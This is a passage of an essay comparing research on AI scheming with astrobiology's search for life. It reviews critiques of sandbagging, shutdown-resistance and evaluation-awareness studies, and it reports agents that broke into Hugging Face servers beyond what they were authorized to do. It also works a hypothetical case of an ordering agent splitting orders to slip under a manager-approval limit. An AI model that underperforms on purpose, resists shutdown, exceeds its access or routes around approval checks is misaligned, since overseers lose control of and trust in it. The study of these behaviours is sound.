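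Control conditions can be missing or too weak. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. This result is consistent with the models simply following instructions. In another study, researchers gave a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut down, and treated its wavering as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver just as much, in which case wavering alone would not be evidence of resistance to shutdown.

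Summerfield and colleagues also object to some of the vocabulary. One paper reported that models often "know" when someone is evaluating them, because the models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can tell photographs of rooms from photographs of fields.

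### Replies to the comparison

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers replied on a web forum, conceding that anyone who wants to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave needs controls, because it is easy to make a model do almost anything by asking. But some studies test a universal claim instead. If a developer says that its model always follows certain rules, one clear violation disproves this, however contrived the situation, just as the mule serves as a counterexample in the debate about life. A single violation doesn't show how often violations occur, and readers are mistaken when they treat it as if it did.

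The same researcher rejected the advice about mental vocabulary. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. The researcher replied that if models play characters, and the characters have beliefs and desires, then it is right to describe the characters in those terms. Users mostly meet the helpful assistant character, so its desires matter for safety whatever lies behind them. Another commenter added that strategic deception can't be defined without attributing beliefs to someone. The critics seem to have the better argument here, as long as researchers test each attribution. Summerfield and colleagues allow that mental terms are sometimes reasonable, and ask for evidence that a model privately represents the truth before anyone calls it deceptive.

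They also accept that the comparison with apes is wrong in one respect. Chimpanzees are no better at language than they were in 1979, but AI models improve every few months, so a careful negative finding may soon be out of date. They conclude that researchers may sometimes need to publish early, but think the field now puts too much weight on speed. AI researchers also have an advantage over Nim's trainers, who gave cues without realising it. A prompt is a written text, so anyone who has it can remove a suspicious sentence and run the experiment again.

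Summerfield and colleagues are right to separate whether a model is scheming from whether to take precautions. They reject the view, held by some, that the standard of evidence should be lower because the harm could be enormous. A person can leave a building when there is a 5 per cent chance of fire without claiming that the building is burning. A developer can likewise take precautions against scheming at a low probability without exaggerating that probability.

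Later papers have mostly accepted the criticism while keeping the concern. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) agrees that some of the experiments produced anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses, and that the scenarios were often unlike real use. It still finds the behaviour concerning and proposes collecting real-world incidents. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, extends the complaint to technical methods. It notes that projects tracing the mechanisms inside networks have reached different conclusions because they chose different measures.

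Newer evidence also answers some of the objections. Højmark and colleagues compared copies of a model that had learned opposite things about the grader, the kind of control that the sandbagging study lacked. The attack on Hugging Face did not take place in a role-play that researchers had written to tempt a model into crime. The agents also weren't just following instructions. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server", and Wijk and colleagues found that many others recognised that the attack was out of bounds.

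A simple explanation is still possible. Training may have rewarded these models so consistently for passing tests that they now try anything that might produce a pass, much as Nim may have signed to get oranges. But Nim's signing was harmless, whereas the agents broke into another company's computers, so an explanation that doesn't involve scheming would reassure people more about the models' motives than about their behaviour.

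### What a negative result is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much both errors reduce the trust a developer can place in a test. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 systems, 200 of which are goal-directed. Of these 200, 140 resemble the cases researchers used to build the test, and the test detects 90 per cent of them. The other 60 are unfamiliar, perhaps because their goals are spread over several parts, and the test detects only 20 per cent of them. It also wrongly classifies 5 per cent of the 800 systems without goals as goal-directed.

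| | Goal-directed, familiar | Goal-directed, unfamiliar | Not goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 126 | 12 | 40 |
| Negative result | 14 | 48 | 760 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 800 |

The test catches 138 of the 200 goal-directed systems, or 69 per cent. Of the 822 systems that test negative, 62 are goal-directed, so a system with a negative result still has a 7.5 per cent chance of being goal-directed.

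A developer who had checked the test only on familiar systems would believe that it catches 90 per cent of all goal-directed systems, and would therefore expect 20 misses among 780 negative results, or 2.6 per cent. The real risk is almost three times as high, and further checks on familiar systems would not reveal the difference.

Improving the test on familiar cases helps little. If researchers raised its catch rate on those cases from 90 to 99 per cent, the developer would expect a risk of about 0.3 per cent after a negative result, but the true risk would only fall from 7.5 to 6.1 per cent. Raising the catch rate on unfamiliar systems from 20 to 50 per cent instead would lower the true risk to 5.5 per cent.

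Unfamiliar systems can also make positive results less reliable. In the table, 178 systems test positive, and 138 of them (78 per cent) are goal-directed. Suppose that half of the 800 systems without goals talk fluently about what they want, because they learned to from human text, and that the test wrongly flags 25 per cent of these instead of 5. False positives then rise from 40 to 120, and only 53 per cent of positive results are correct. A developer who retrained every flagged system would retrain almost as many systems without goals as systems with them.

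Real developers have no such table. They can measure the 90 per cent detection rate for familiar systems, but to measure the 20 per cent rate for unfamiliar ones they would need a collection of unfamiliar goal-directed systems, and if they had one, those systems would no longer be unfamiliar. They also don't know what share of goal-directed systems is unfamiliar, and the result depends heavily on it. If all 200 goal-directed systems were unfamiliar, the test would miss 160 of them, and a negative result would lower the chance that a system is goal-directed only from 20 per cent to 17.

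## Searching without a settled definition

Researchers have to find unfamiliar cases before they can measure how often a test misses them. Astrobiologists also need to find unfamiliar cases, but it is hard to say what they should look for without a definition or a theory of life. In 2012, Carol Cleland, who argued against defining life too early, proposed a way to search without either. Her fullest account of it is in *The Quest for a Universal Theory of Life* (Cleland 2019).

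### Looking for anomalies instead of life

Cleland advises scientists to look for anomalies, things that resemble life in some ways and differ from it in others, so that nobody can confidently class them as living or non-living. Viking's Labeled Release experiment produced such a result. After the second dose of nutrients, about 30 per cent of the gas from the first dose disappeared, which nobody had expected of microbes or of lifeless soil. The experiment's designers still announced that they had found life, because the first response had met the criteria agreed beforehand, but most of their colleagues rejected the claim. Cleland thinks both sides should have reported a result they did not understand instead of deciding whether it was life.

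Scientists search using her tentative criteria, which they can revise as they learn. Anything they find that meets enough of these criteria deserves closer study, even if it fails one that seemed fundamental.

The list can include features that nobody considers essential to life. Some bacteria that live in bogs make chains of tiny, very pure magnetite crystals, which they use as compasses. Most organisms don't make such crystals, so no definition of life would mention them. But the crystals look unusual beside those formed by ordinary geological processes, and in 1996 researchers reported similar ones in a meteorite from Mars. Chemists later made comparable crystals without any organisms, and most astrobiologists now reject the biological explanation. On Cleland's view, researchers had good reason to study the meteorite because of the crystals, and to give the crystals less weight after the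 later experiments.

A criterion can be too specific or too general. Viking's nutrient solution suited bacteria that grow in laboratories, but biologists have since learned that about 99 per cent of Earth's microbes don't grow in them. The criterion "keeps itself going by drawing energy from its surroundings" is too general because it also applies to a tornado. Cleland recommends starting between these extremes and adjusting in either direction.

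The strategy also affects where to look. In a workshop discussion published as *A Discussion on the Chemical Origins of Life* (Rahm, Cleland and colleagues, 2026), the chemist Valentina Erastova pointed out that the best place to find organic matter may be a poor place to find anomalies. Noticing a molecule that should not be there requires a site where the lifeless chemistry is well understood and predictable.

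### Whether a tentative criterion is a definition

A sceptic could say that Cleland still uses a definition under another name. To call an anomaly "potentially biological", she needs some idea of what is biological, and a list of features with a rule about how many are enough looks much like the family-resemblance definitions that Abbott and Persson tested. Kelly Smith, quoted in Quanta Magazine, says that an experiment run without a clear idea of its target "ultimately settles nothing".

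The sceptic is right that the criteria come from a concept of life based on Earth, as Cleland herself says. Her approach differs in what scientists do with the results. Suppose a mission brings back three samples and checks each for ten signs of life and ten signs of lifeless chemistry. The first shows nine signs of life and one of lifeless chemistry, the second shows six of each, and the third shows one sign of life and nine of lifeless chemistry. A team that wants to know which samples are probably alive will rank them in that order, and may drop the second if money is short. Cleland's team would also study the first, but would give the second special attention, because a very strange organism is likely to look like a mix of the two to observers from Earth.

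So the two approaches can lead a mission to spend its money differently, even with identical lists. A scientist who calls the list a "working definition", revises it freely and follows up the mixed cases is already doing what Cleland asks, and disagrees with Cleland only about whether to call the list a definition.

In a debate published as *What is Life* (2006), Cleland illustrated the danger of taking a list of defining features too seriously. Alchemists defined water by its power to dissolve things, so they classed nitric acid as a kind of water, *aqua fortis*. Broadening the definition may not remove this danger. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes a proposal by Bartlett and Wong to search for "lyfe", a wider category that requires a system to use up free energy, promote its own production, keep its condition steady and learn, but notes that such definitions still tend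 to be inspired by life on Earth.

A different criticism is that scientists may not recognise unfamiliar life without a theory, however open-minded they are. *Searching for Life, Mindful of Lyfe's Possibilities* gives the example of infectious disease, which people blamed on "bad air" for centuries. They saw the effects of microbes every day but did not know that living things caused them until biologists developed the germ theory in the nineteenth century. This is a serious limit on Cleland's strategy, but it does not favour definitions, since a medieval definition of life would not have included microbes either.

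### Counting the steps to build a molecule

Some astrobiologists have looked for signs of life that do not depend on Earth's biochemistry. The best known is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from its basic parts when anything already built can be reused. *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021) used the index to tell the products of living things from other molecules.

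Strings of letters show how the counting works. Building ABABABAB takes three steps: joining A to B, AB to another AB, and ABAB to another ABAB. ABCDEFGH is just as long but takes seven steps because it has no repeated parts. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. Scientists can estimate the index with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces, without first knowing the molecule's full structure.

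The test rests on the idea that chance could produce a complicated molecule once but would not keep producing the same one. *Measuring Molecular Complexity* conjectures that, without life, each extra step makes a molecule exponentially less likely, so molecules with a high index never accumulate in detectable amounts. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) reports that, among samples including living material, meteorites, simple chemical mixtures and unlabelled unknowns, every molecule with an index above 15 and more than 10,000 copies came from living things.

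The right threshold depends on how much material there is. Suppose, for illustration, that each step makes a molecule ten times rarer. Even without life, a sample of 10²² molecules would then contain about 10,000 copies of a typical molecule with an index of 18. A sample a thousand times larger would contain as many copies of a typical molecule with an index of 21. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) builds this dependence into a simple model. It puts the limit for lifeless chemistry at about 13 in millimolar laboratory samples and predicts about 16 for a thousand moles of material, with some allowance for the instrument's resolution.

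Minerals are a problem for any such threshold. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* calculated the index for clusters of atoms that form in water and become the building units of some crystals. The most complex, from the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite, form without organisms and reached 21, which is well above 15 and above the 16 predicted for a thousand moles.

A defender could apply the threshold only to organic molecules, which contain carbon. Planners of a possible mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus have organic molecules in mind, and *Science Objectives for Flagship-Class Mission Concepts* recommends combining the index with knowledge of the moon's geochemistry. The restriction is sensible for Enceladus, but excluding minerals because they lack carbon assumes something about what life is made of.

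*On the Salient Limitations of the Methods of Assembly Theory* (2022) makes the more general objection that a short, simple process can sometimes produce an object that takes many steps to assemble. The first thousand digits of π have few repeated parts, for example, but a short computer program can print them. The critics prove that such "deceiver" processes can exist for any level of statistical confidence. The proof doesn't show that one of these processes makes molecules in nature, but the mineral clusters suggest that at least something similar does occur there.

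These criticisms refute the claim that an index of 15 is an unambiguous sign of life. They are weaker objections to using the index as a tentative criterion, because an abundant molecule with an index of 21 is still worth investigating further. *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* proposes using the index together with machine learning.

The index has an advantage over most signs of life because its threshold is based on what lifeless chemistry cannot do. Scientists have only one biosphere to study, but plenty of lifeless chemistry, in meteorites, on other planets and in the laboratory.

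Martin Rahm uses the same advantage with a simple molecule. N₄, four nitrogen atoms in a pyramid, would release about 13.5 megajoules per kilogram when it turned into ordinary nitrogen, roughly three times as much as TNT. Rahm spent several years trying to make it and failed. He argues that if a probe found a pool of it on Saturn's moon Titan, no lifeless process could plausibly explain so much stored energy. Dirk Schulze-Makuch replied that whatever made the N₄ would itself need large molecules, and that scientists should look for those as well.

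### Explanations nobody has thought of

Arguments of this kind work by elimination, so they are only as reliable as the list of alternatives, which has often been too short. *A Probabilistic Framework for Quantifying Biological Complexity* (2017) notes that researchers proposed a certain ratio of iron isotopes as a sign of life in 1999, and that others published evidence of a lifeless source in 2001. A 2002 paper called the magnetite crystals "A Robust Biosignature". According to Nautilus' *Will We Know Alien Life When We See It?*, critics soon objected to a 2020 report of phosphine gas on Venus, arguing that the gas might have been sulphur dioxide and that, if it was phosphine, volcanoes might have produced it.

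Peter Vickers and colleagues argue in *Confidence of Life Detection* (2023) that confidence in a detection should depend on how thoroughly scientists have explored the possible explanations, and that they have not done this very thoroughly for most proposed signs of life.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a site has a 10 per cent chance of hosting life, that life would produce a certain signal half the time, and that known lifeless processes would produce it once in a thousand times. After detecting the signal, the probability of life is

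0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.98

Now suppose that, if the site is lifeless, there is a 10 per cent chance that some process nobody has thought of is at work there, and that it would also produce the signal half the time. The probability of life falls to

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001)) = 0.52

Ruling out every known process completely would raise this only to 0.53. If the chance of an unknown process were 1 per cent instead of 10, the answer would be 0.90. Nobody knows which figure to use, so Vickers and colleagues doubt that scientists can put a meaningful number on their confidence. They recommend the graded wording that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for uncertain findings.

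Scientists can still make progress by elimination. According to the *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022), each non-biological explanation they propose and then rule out strengthens the case for life, though elimination never amounts to proof.

The same gap appears when a researcher concludes that an AI system has a goal because habit, chance and imitation cannot explain its behaviour. Language models are only a few years old, so researchers have probably identified few of the other possible explanations.

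### Making new examples

Scientists could try to make a second kind of life instead of searching for one. Cleland thinks this is unlikely to solve the single-sample problem, because the makers take either their materials or their idea of life from Earth.

Synthetic cells are still made mostly from the materials of existing life. In 2016 Craig Venter's team announced a bacterium with only 473 genes, whose genome they had designed and assembled. But they put that genome into an existing cell whose own genome they had removed, and the result used the ordinary genetic code and proteins. Another team added an artificial pair of letters to the DNA of a living bacterium, which copied them for generations, although the new letters didn't yet do anything. Such experiments can show that a feature of Earth's biochemistry is not essential, but not how life would turn out if it started from something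 else. Cleland accepts that a cell built from quite different molecules would be truly alien life, but doubts that chemists could find the right molecules without a theory to guide them.

In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a computer world of digital organisms, which were programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for memory and processing time. Ray considered them alive. Cleland objects that this assumes life is an abstract pattern that can exist in any material, when life, like water, may have to be made of something in particular. A simulation of photosynthesis, for example, produces no actual sugar. This argument is stronger for metabolism than for reproduction, because a program that copies itself in a computer's memory produces a real second program. Tierra also stopped producing new forms after a while, unlike life on Earth.

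Ray started Tierra with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with many strings of random code, each 64 bytes long. The software repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and split it in two again. At first almost nothing happened. In many runs, after thousands of rounds, a string appeared that copied itself over its partner, and its copies soon took over, even though nobody had written that program or rewarded copying.

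The experiment adds one example to our narrow sample of self-copying systems that arose from parts that did not copy themselves. The example is fairly independent of life on Earth, since the programs inherited nothing from any organism. But the researchers chose a programming language with commands for copying a byte, and no self-copying programs emerged in another simple language they tried. The programs also have no metabolism, so we can't learn from them whether life needs one.

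Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard propose something similar for goals in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They recommend putting many agents into a realistic simulation and watching for when goal-directed behaviour appears. Without first deciding what any agent wants, observers would place the agents under different constraints and record features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. They compare this to training pilots in a flight simulator, where mistakes do no harm.

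Rajcic and Søgaard concede that simulations may not resemble real use, and that people will use agents in ways nobody simulated. The choice of agents also limits what researchers can learn. A simulated town of language models might show which conditions bring out persistence, but the models learned about persistence from human writing, so it would not have originated in the town. Agents that began with random code or random networks would be better evidence of how persistence originates, though they would probably be much simpler. Observers must still decide what to record as persistence, so they too are using tentative criteria.

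### A procedure for AI systems

Cleland wrote about planets, and applying her strategy to AI goes beyond her argument. One version would have five steps:

1. Write down the criterion and the cases it came from.
2. Use several tests that rest on different assumptions.
3. Record any behaviour that none of the tests explains.
4. Repeat the tests with the boundary of the system drawn in different places.
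5. Revise the criterion when a result agreed on in advance occurs.

In a hypothetical example, a chain of hardware shops uses an AI system to order stock. One language model forecasts demand, a second buys from suppliers, and both can read and add to a shared file of notes. The chain has told the system to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost, and wants to know whether the system pursues anything else.

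The testers count a system as pursuing an outcome if it finds a new way to reach the outcome when the old way fails, and drops actions that have stopped helping. They note that this criterion comes from experiments on rats, people and single programs in mazes, where one body or one program did both the learning and the acting. They agree to revise it if a system ever meets one condition but not the other.

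They then run three tests. They score the orders against the assigned goal, which assumes they have thought of the right goal. They change suppliers' prices, which assumes the system will detect the change. They train a probe to read expected costs from the buying model's activations, which assumes the model stores them in a readable form. For comparison, they give the same sales figures to an ordinary program that reorders whenever stock runs low, their equivalent of well-understood lifeless chemistry. All three tests suggest that the AI system pursues full shelves and low costs.

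But a clerk notices that the system splits large orders so that each part falls just below €5,000, the level at which a manager has to approve an order. Splitting raises delivery charges, so the assigned goal doesn't explain it, and the ordinary program never does it. The testers record the behavior instead of dismissing it as a quirk, then make four changes, one at a time.

| Change | What the system does | What this resembles |
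|---|---|---|
| Raise the approval limit to €8,000 | Keeps each part just below €8,000 | Pursuing a goal |
| Make approval instant | Goes on splitting orders | A habit, or a goal other than saving time |
| Apply the limit to each day's total, so that splitting is useless | Goes on splitting orders | A habit |
| Delete the shared notes | Stops, then starts again two weeks later | Unclear |

Next the testers vary the boundary of the system they are testing. The buying model never splits orders when they test it without the notes, and the forecasting model places no orders at all. They find the line "keep each order under the approval limit" in the notes. The buying model had written it after a slow approval left a shop without paint, and had followed it ever since. Two weeks after the testers delete the notes, another approval is slow, and the model writes a similar line.

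The system therefore twice found a way around an obstacle, but kept using it after it stopped helping. The two halves of the criterion give different results, so the testers revise it. They now record separately whether a system finds new means and whether it drops useless ones, and they add a question about how long a written rule outlasts the reason for it. They also go back to the records of systems they tested earlier.

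They have not decided whether the system has a goal of avoiding managers. The note about the paint makes delay the most likely explanation, but there may be others they haven't considered. They can now predict that deleting a note will stop the behaviour only until the next slow approval. If they had tested the buying model alone, they would have found nothing.

### What the search costs

The shops had one clerk and one oddity, but a company with millions of transcripts will find more odd behaviour than its staff can investigate, and most of it will have dull causes. Cleland argues that nobody can design a formula for choosing what to investigate, because anomalies violate expectations in ways nobody foresaw, as the disappearing gas on Mars did, so people have to judge which ones are promising.

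Statistics can help with part of the search. Nautilus describes a proposal by David Kinney and Chris Kempes to collect data on the atmospheres of as many planets as possible and study the most unusual ones first. They don't need a definition of life, but they assume that organisms change their planet's atmosphere, that life is rare among the planets we can observe, and that no common lifeless process has the same effect. The assumption about rarity may be wrong for AI. If most language-model agents have learned the same goal from similar training, that goal will look normal, and a search for outliers will flag the few agents that lack it.

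People also need a background theory to notice an anomaly, but the same theory gives them a ready way to explain the anomaly away. Several leading astronomers recorded Uranus as a star between 1690 and 1780, before William Herschel noticed that it was a disk. Biologists who found giant viruses inside amoebae took them for bacteria because they seemed too big to be viruses, and nobody corrected the mistake for about ten years. Engineers will likewise attribute a strange order from a model to imitation if they believe it only imitates text, and to scheming if they expect it to scheme.

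*What is life?* agrees that the search needs an open mind but, for practical reasons, defends the more traditional approach of designing it around a hypothesis drawn from life on Earth, the only life we are certain of. That is reasonable when a spacecraft has room for only a few instruments. Cleland's strategy allows this, as long as someone also records what the instruments were not built to explain.

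A developer may have to decide within weeks whether to release a model, and can't investigate every anomaly first. The hardware chain could immediately apply its approval limit to daily totals, which would protect its money whether the system was pursuing a goal or following an old note. Developers don't always have such an easy precaution. If the only safe response to an anomaly is to withhold the model, they have to weigh the drawbacks of delay against a risk that nobody can yet quantify.
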